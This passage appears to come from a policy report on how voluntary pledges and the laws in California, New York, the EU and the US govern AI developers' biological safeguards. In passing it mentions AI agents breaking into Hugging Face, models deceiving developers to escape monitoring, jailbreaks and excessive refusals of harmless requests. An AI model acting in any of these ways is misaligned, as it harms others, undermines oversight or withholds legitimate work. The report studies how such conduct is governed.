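Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is some evidence that a company's share price does not always fall when it delays a model. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption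 had circulated over the weekend.

Outsiders also have trouble telling how much Anthropic gave up. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham. The public can't settle this, though evaluators inside the company may be able to.

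Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. In September, Karpf (2026) had observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race, and had argued against leaving the industry to police itself. A company in second place or short of money might have decided differently.

### A small model of the competitive problem

Competition can lead a company to drop a safeguard that it believes in. The following model is invented, as are all its numbers, but it shows how this happens. Suppose that a developer keeps a safeguard when

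$$h + P \ge c + g$$

Here *h* is the loss the developer itself would suffer from the added risk if it dropped the safeguard, and *P* is the penalty it would expect for doing so. On the other side, *c* is the cost of running the safeguard, and *g* is the business the developer would win by dropping it. All four are in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

| Invented case | h | P | c | g | Comparison | Result |
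|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 is less than 5 | Drops the safeguard |
| Expected penalty of 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 equals 5 | Keeps it |
| Same penalty, but a competitor has released an unguarded model | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 is less than 5 | Drops it |
| No penalty, but a cheaper and more precise safeguard | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 equals 2 | Keeps it |

With no penalty, the developer saves 2 and gains 3 by dropping the safeguard, which outweighs its own expected loss of 2. An expected penalty *P* of 3 or more reverses the decision. *P* depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. If a regulator would notice only one breach in ten, the penalty has to be 30 for *P* to equal 3.

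In the third case, *h* falls because an attacker could now use the competitor's model, so this developer's safeguard prevents less harm. The old penalty is then no longer enough to hold the developer to its pledge. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's refusal to commit itself alone. It makes sense for each company separately, but if every developer reserves the right to respond this way, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

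A company's own interest is also a poor guide to what is good for everyone, because most victims of an epidemic would be neither shareholders nor customers of the company whose AI model helped to cause it. In the model's first case, the developer would still drop the safeguard if doing so added 20 units of expected harm to the world and the developer bore only 2 of them.

In practice, several conditions raise *h*. One is the prospect of a lawsuit, and California's case against OpenAI suggests that a company's public assurances can weaken its legal position. Another is the opinion of employees and recruits. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account is plausible because AI companies compete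 hard for researchers, although he is describing the success of his own strategy. This pressure also works only for practices that recruits can see.

The business at stake, *g*, falls when a safeguard frustrates fewer legitimate users. GPT-6 Astra blocked more harmless requests than its predecessor, and each of those refusals gives a biologist a reason to try a competitor. More precise filters and trusted access for approved researchers would reduce *g*. A large lead over competitors may also reduce it, since the leading company has less need to win customers by weakening safeguards.

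Running costs can also be considerable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the breach has a computing overhead of about 20%. That monitoring is not specific to biology, but its overhead gives an idea of how large *c* can be.

The model leaves out the possibility that a company's managers accept a loss because they think doing so is right. Anthropic's delays could be an example, but it could equally be that *g* was small. An outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell which explanation is correct, and the two lead to different predictions about what Anthropic would do if a competitor caught up.

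### Whether pledges prepare good law

Supporters of pledges can point out that companies acted before legislators did. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, more than seven months before California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed its threshold, so a legislature waiting for conclusive evidence of danger would have required nothing at that point. Pledges can also outlast a change of government. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed legal requirements, but nobody undid the White House commitments.

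The record supports this argument for the largest developers, but much less for the others. The September 2023 signatories had public evidence for fewer than half of the indicators. By December 2025, far fewer companies had published safety policies than had signed the Seoul commitments. Acting early is of limited use if the companies that most need a rule are the slowest to adopt it.

Another argument for voluntary pledges is that companies can correct them quickly. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, though its earlier revisions better show why this might be useful. The 2023 policy called for a full round of tests after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic found that this led its teams to test often rather than well, and changed the interval to six months. It also dropped a fixed rule on how much computing power to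 use when drawing out a model's abilities, because new research could make such details obsolete. A statute that copied the 2023 text would have kept these flawed rules in force until legislators amended it.

But a company that can revise its pledge quickly won't necessarily improve it. Anthropic did make its policy more demanding in March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. The changes to testing, the removal of the promise to pause, and the narrower security standard of May 2025 all gave the company more freedom. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, but it judged those reasons itself and benefited from the result.

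Supporters also argue that pledges let lawmakers see how a policy works before they make it compulsory, a point several people made to the news site Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Pledges have influenced legislation. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislation now influences company frameworks too, since OpenAI (2026) has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that fits its practices to the Californian and European rules. In that document OpenAI credits METR's original proposal as one of its sources.

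In California, at least, lawmakers mainly adopted the companies' practice of writing and publishing a framework. Pledges have shown that a large company can do this, and that it can run classifiers on a popular product and still attract customers. It is much less clear that they have shown which safeguards work, because companies keep much of the evidence private. Wang and colleagues found the least public information on protecting model weights, and a legislator could have learned very little about it from the first year and a half of pledges.

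It is also too early to say whether laws do better. Wang and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 on the strengths and weaknesses of either approach, since most of the policies were so new.

Lawmakers may learn the most from the promise that Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic, a safety-minded company, had promised to stop regardless of what its competitors did, and after two and a half years it decided that it could not bind itself in this way. It also wrote in the same policy that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if outside bodies decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

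## What the laws in force require of AI developers

Three laws turn parts of the companies' voluntary practice into duties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has been enacted but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

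The main duties in all three laws apply only to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and the two American state laws add a revenue test.

### How each law defines the danger

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of several listed things. The one that covers biology is giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, uses the same definition.

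Neither state defines "expert-level". The companies' own thresholds mostly concern help for people with little training, and such help need not be expert. A prosecutor could argue that patient, tailored help of this kind is equivalent to working with an expert, and a company could argue that it is not. No court seems to have settled the question.

Both states exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This sets a baseline, as the companies' policies do, but one that is harder to weaken. If a competitor releases a model without safeguards, a developer cannot use that model's answers to argue that its own model's answers add no risk. Meta's "uniquely enable" wording might allow that argument.

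The EU uses the broader term "systemic risk". The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the EU rules cover the same weapons as the American ones, but also societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The EU's list of serious incidents includes "death or serious harm to a person", whereas a biological attack meets the American definition only if it kills or injures more than 50 people or does very costly damage.

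### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A law can require a company to publish a safety policy, to follow it, to reduce risk to a given level, or to report when something goes wrong. Each of the three laws imposes a different combination of these duties.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Yes, on how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Yes, describing "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Yes for companies that sign the Code, though a redacted or summarised version is enough |
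| Follow the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes for companies that sign the Code |
| Reduce risk to a set level | No | No | The Act requires mitigation but sets no numerical level |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred; the same 24-hour rule | The Act requires reports; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
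| Choose the capability threshold | The developer | The developer | The provider, though the regulator can demand more mitigation |

California also requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Developers can redact trade secrets or anything whose publication would endanger public safety, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

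California requires a summary of a company's evaluations of weapons risks if the company's own framework calls for them. This partly answers the criticism in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) that the laws require companies to publish a framework but don't specifically address these evaluations. But the paper's main demand is that companies submit the evaluations themselves to an outside body with the expertise to judge them, which California does not require.

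SB 53 differs most clearly from the 2023 pledges in requiring developers to follow their published policies. A developer can still change its policy, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not let the Attorney General reject a justification because it is weak. A company that had promised in its SB 53 framework to pause, as Anthropic once did in its own policy, could therefore lawfully withdraw the promise by publishing the revised framework and a justification within that period.

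A company that keeps two frameworks, as OpenAI does, might also put its more ambitious promises in the one it did not write for SB 53. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the state could argue that both documents count. If the state lost that argument, it could still rely on the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

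Neither California nor New York specifies how safe a model has to be. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. A developer with a high threshold and modest safeguards could comply by publishing both and keeping to them. xAI's current policy is to release a model if it judges the risk acceptable, which might well satisfy the duty to describe an approach. New York requires detail, which could make such a general statement harder to defend.

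New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The policy-tracking firm MultiState reported in 2025 that the original RAISE bill would have prohibited developers from releasing any model that they themselves determined would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The final law does not include this prohibition. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding proposals failed and those close to existing industry practice passed.

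### Incident reports

New York's 72 hours sounds much stricter than California's 15 days. For biological misuse, though, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and the two states share it. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually materialised;
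- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under the state laws, if thieves took the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until someone was hurt. A jailbreak that made such a model answer dangerous questions for a month would not count as an incident either, if no attack followed. Early warning would be most useful to other developers and the police for events like these. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement covers vulnerabilities and threats that the state laws leave out, but its members share that information with each other, not necessarily with a government.

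The reporting period might also start long after an attack. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident. Investigators could take months to connect an outbreak to someone's conversations with a chatbot, and the developer might never find out.

The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines according to the type of harm. CSIS lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, property, rights or the environment. A company would therefore have longer to report a death in Europe than in New York. But in Europe it would have to report even a single death, and the theft of model weights would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody had yet used them.

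### Who checks in California and New York

Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The Act gives neither that office nor the Attorney General a specific power to test a model or to demand the evaluations behind a summary. Using an outside evaluator is optional. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire one, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS.

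Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concluded that enforcement would have to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". The advocacy group wanted a stronger federal law, but its description fits SB 53's text. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these sources because staff can see whether a classifier was actually running. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

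New York dropped whistleblower protections from its law during negotiations, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. But the state will have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and consider requiring further reports or publications. Developers need the office's agreement to provide summaries of internal risk on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California they only have to announce the schedule. Large developers will pay the office's costs.

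They must also file a disclosure statement with the office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, not safety. A company that files it correctly doesn't need the office's approval to release a model.

CSIS reports that Illinois's recently approved S.B. 315 requires third-party evaluation, a requirement that California and New York both removed.

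### How the EU combines a binding duty with a voluntary code

The EU's legislators wanted binding rules for the most capable models but did not want to fix technical details while the technology was changing quickly, so they divided the work between a statute, a code and a regulator.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties apply whether or not a provider has signed any voluntary commitment, but they are very general. For example, the Act does not specify which tests a provider should use to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen.

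The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the Act's duties into specific measures, and a company can sign it to show that it complies. The measures include bringing in outside evaluators, unless the company's model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find adequate experts. Industry representatives objected that even with these exceptions, the measure went beyond the Act. But the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that wrote the Code's measures for reducing technical risks, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for companies that cannot find experts could matter in biology, where few people have both the necessary expertise and permission to handle the sensitive details.

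A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it meets the same duties. GovAI explains that the Commission still uses the Code to inform its judgment of that alternative. The provider may have a harder job than a signatory, since it has to persuade the regulator that its own method is good enough.

The European Commission's AI Office oversees both groups. Soares (2026) reported for Tech Policy Press that the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year after the duties began. During that year, the Commission still held technical compliance dialogues with providers, which it describes as "a first tool of choice".

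If talks fail, the office has stronger powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can first require documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, and can fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. A Commission spokesman has said that in the most serious cases the office can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

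The EU is therefore the only one of the three jurisdictions whose AI law lets a regulator inspect a model, disagree with the company's judgment and order a stronger safeguard. The provider still makes the first decision about which risks are acceptable. How much the regulator's powers matter depends on the office's staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the office's evaluation unit, who have to cover cybersecurity, loss of control and manipulation as well as biology.

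### GovAI's criticisms of the biological rules

GovAI's October 2026 report on the EU rules identifies three problems that make biological risk hard to oversee.

Its first criticism is that a regulator cannot easily compare evaluations from different companies, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. For instance, OpenAI and SecureBio treated refused questions differently when they scored GPT-6 Astra, so a regulator who compared their percentages directly could draw the wrong conclusion.

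GovAI also finds that companies have mostly evaluated the standard public version of a model and paid less consistent attention to other versions, including the less restricted ones offered to vetted users through trusted access. Vetting reduces the chance that an approved user is dangerous, but if it fails or somebody steals an approved account, the public version's test results don't measure the risk from the less restricted version.

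The remaining criticism is that regulators have little information about how companies monitor for new biological dangers, who is told when they find one, and what the company does next, before or after release.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

1. Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access.
2. Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release.
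3. Report how well safeguards perform and how well they withstand attempts at biological misuse.
4. Link each capability threshold to named responses.
5. Report biological uplift in a standard format.

Companies could adopt some of these quickly. OpenAI already publishes the share of biological jailbreak attempts that its models refuse. Those figures showed a large gap between Astra and the cheaper models in its family, which a general assurance of adequate safeguards would have hidden. A standard format for reporting uplift would also help. It would not require every company to use the same test, so companies could keep replacing tests that had become too easy for their models.

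The fourth recommendation will probably meet more resistance, because following it would mean Anthropic returning to something like the fixed lists of controls it has abandoned. Fixed lists would be somewhat less flexible, but an outsider could then check whether a company had done what its threshold required without having to judge a long and partly confidential argument.

GovAI presents its recommendations as ways to meet requirements that the Code states in general terms. Some of the recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code, and until it does, a provider that ignores them is not clearly breaking any rule.

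### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, before those powers took effect, and Anthropic reported similar incidents with its own models. Euronews described these incidents as the first test of the rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning both companies.

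The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model by early December, which is unsurprising after four months, particularly for an office that prefers to begin with dialogue. The incidents exposed a weakness in relying on companies for information. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, from businesses that build on the models, and from whistleblowers.

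These cases concern cybersecurity. They show that the Commission will use its powers to ask questions, but they do not yet show how it would judge a company's biological safeguards. The evidence about those safeguards is more secret, and failures that cause no harm may leave no visible trace.

California's enforcement is harder to follow. Its November suit against OpenAI relies at least partly on the state's older unfair-competition law and also concerns hacking. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public cannot readily find out whether a developer has reported a biological incident. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027. New York cannot enforce its law until January.

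### What a breach would cost a large developer

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The RAISE Act caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Take a developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion. Its maximum fine in the EU would be

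$$0.03 \times \$30\ \text{billion} = \$900\ \text{million}$$

The table compares this with the penalties in the two states. The last column shows how long the company would take to bring in that much revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of turnover | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.003% | About 18 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.003% | About 18 minutes |
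| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.01% | About 53 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $900 million | 3% | About 11 days |

California would have to prove 900 violations, and New York 301, for their fines to match the EU's maximum. The difference also widens as a company grows. A developer with a turnover of $500 million, about the smallest to which the state penalties apply, could be fined at most 0.2% of its turnover for one violation in California. At $30 billion, the same fine is a 60 times smaller share of turnover, although the company's models are probably more capable and more widely used.

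Suppose, for illustration, that a biological safeguard costs this developer 1% of its turnover, or $300 million a year, in computing and lost customers. The developer would save money by dropping the safeguard even if the state were certain to catch it and impose a single $1 million fine. The EU's maximum fine would make dropping the safeguard unprofitable if the developer expected at least a one-in-three chance of paying it. That is a high chance, given that the regulator is small, starts with dialogue and need not impose the maximum. Because the EU's maximum is a percentage of turnover, its fines could be a serious deterrent, but the Commission has yet to show that it would impose fines that large.

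The state caps on fines may understate what a violation would cost a company. Neither law specifies how to count violations, so a prosecutor might treat each model, report or false statement as a separate one. Both laws leave other legal duties intact, so California can pursue the same conduct under its unfair-competition law. A company could also lose customers and employees if a court found that it had broken its own published safety policy. These effects may well be larger than the fine, but they depend on somebody discovering the breach, and the states have given themselves few ways to do so.

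New York's original bill allowed higher penalties, up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Even $30 million would be only 0.1% of this developer's turnover. A company would probably worry far more about being stopped from selling its model, and of the three laws only the EU's includes a power to block sales of unsafe models.

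### The four California bills that OpenAI supported

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI announced its support for four California bills and called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules. The company had also pushed to toughen SB 53, which it originally opposed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed all four bills by the end of the month. One of them, SB 1119, protects children who use companion chatbots and does not address biology.

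SB 813 and AB 1405 create a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models, and a state registry of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) adds that the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the laws. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

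An auditor could presumably use this arrangement to check whether a developer runs the biological safeguards in its SB 53 framework. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, so the new laws mainly set rules for voluntary audits. They could become more important if California later made audits compulsory, since the state would already have a way to decide who is qualified. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. But WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia.

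On 18 September, Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). These regulations could eventually add to SB 53's requirements, but the order itself does not bind developers.

AB 1864 is the only one of the four written for biological safeguards, and it places no duties on AI developers as such. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) covers companies that supply synthetic DNA or RNA and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers, although the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* described it as requiring AI models to follow federal screening standards. To produce, sell or deliver their products in California, these companies must follow the September 2024 federal screening framework and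 publicly attest that they do so. AB 1864 makes compulsory anything the framework says a company "should" do. OpenAI was therefore supporting a duty for another industry, though that industry's safeguards could stop some of the people whom OpenAI's own safeguards had missed.

The penalty under AB 1864 is up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues. After 201 days, a DNA supplier could owe more than the maximum SB 53 sets for a single violation by the largest AI developer in the state.

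## Proposals for a national mandate in the United States

No federal statute requires AI developers to test their models for biological misuse or to keep safeguards against it, and the federal government relies on voluntary agreements instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests models before release if their developers agree. CAISI focuses on risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

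These agreements give a company access to government experts, who may know more about real threats than its own staff do. But a company can refuse to take part, and CAISI has no power to block the release of a model that does badly in its tests.

### The 2026 executive order

President Trump added another voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to set up classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to do any of the following:

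- ask the government whether its model is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- help choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also rules out using this arrangement to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

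The order does not mention biology. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking. Such models may be rare, since the most capable models tend to be good at both, but the classified tests would still measure only hacking. NIST is only one of the bodies that the departments must consult. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that reviews under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which could extend them to biology.

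Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) also attributes the delay to concerns about regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders said the final order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding.

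The public cannot easily judge whether Sanders is right. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, which proposes ways to strengthen the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

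The testers' independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the article calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (apparently a new name for CAISI), had begun reporting informally to a White House office. If the centre answers to political officials, its staff may find it harder to warn about a favoured company's model, and the public may be less willing to believe them when they call a model safe.

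### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The administration has been more willing to act against state rules. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a December 2025 order aimed to counter state AI regulation, and that a March 2026 policy framework recommended to Congress a unified federal approach. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

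On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 269-page draft covers frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

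The draft's most disputed provision would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group instead complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

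Seven weeks later, the six members who had backed the draft introduced a revised version of its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It narrows preemption to fewer subjects but drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that dozens of other AI bills are competing for attention. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has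 not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

### Larger developers would have more duties

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into groups by how much computing power they use, how much they earn and how much they spend on AI. Each group has its own duties plus those of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
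|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register with the government |
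| Very large frontier | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official could raise the limits in the table but not lower them, even if cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous.

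The safety frameworks closely resemble those that California's SB 53 already requires, and developers would still choose their own capability thresholds. The main addition is outside checking. An auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its framework, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. For a very large developer, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework itself was adequate, so a company with a lax framework could pass its audit but fail verification. A developer that had spent $9 billion over three years would need only the audit.

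The verifier would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report. These requirements would make it embarrassing to ignore a verifier. However, the bill penalizes failing to hire a verifier, obstructing one or misrepresenting the response, but does not expressly penalize rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap.

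### No safeguard standard for biology

The FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives mentions biology only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which uses the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws. The state laws refer to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the Act refers to "assistance that is not publicly available". The Act's wording is better suited to biological misuse, because help can be below expert level and still be something a novice couldn't get elsewhere.

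The bill doesn't require any particular biological safeguard, such as a classifier or user vetting, or say how well one must work. It asks verifiers to apply a general test instead. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *m* the harm it would do, a simple version of the test is

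$$B > p \times m$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model brings $60 billion in benefits and has a 0.1% chance of contributing to an epidemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Suppose also that a $200 million classifier would reduce the expected harm to $2 billion. The classifier is worth buying, but the model passes without it. The test compares a model's total benefit with its total risk, but a regulator would usually want to know whether one more safeguard is worth its cost. The test also gets easier to pass as models become more useful, even if the biological risk stays the same.

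Verifiers would also have trouble estimating *p*. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of one kind of epidemic was so wide that two careful verifiers could disagree by a factor of more than 80.

The Under Secretary could still set a more specific biological standard, and would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Under the bill, expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on which verifiers to license, and verifiers could subcontract biological tests to specialists. All this depends on an office that doesn't exist yet, and a future Under Secretary could write demanding rules for biology or hardly any.

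### Incidents, penalties and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Under the state laws, a theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. The federal rule would give the government a chance to act before a stolen model was used. But a jailbreak that defeated a model's biological safeguards for a month would still not count unless it led to a catastrophe.

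The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, the same as in California, but each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. Take the developer from the previous section, with a turnover of $30 billion and a biological safeguard that costs it $300 million a year. If its framework promised this safeguard and it dropped it for a year, the largest possible fine would be

$$365 \times \$1\ \text{million} = \$365\ \text{million}$$

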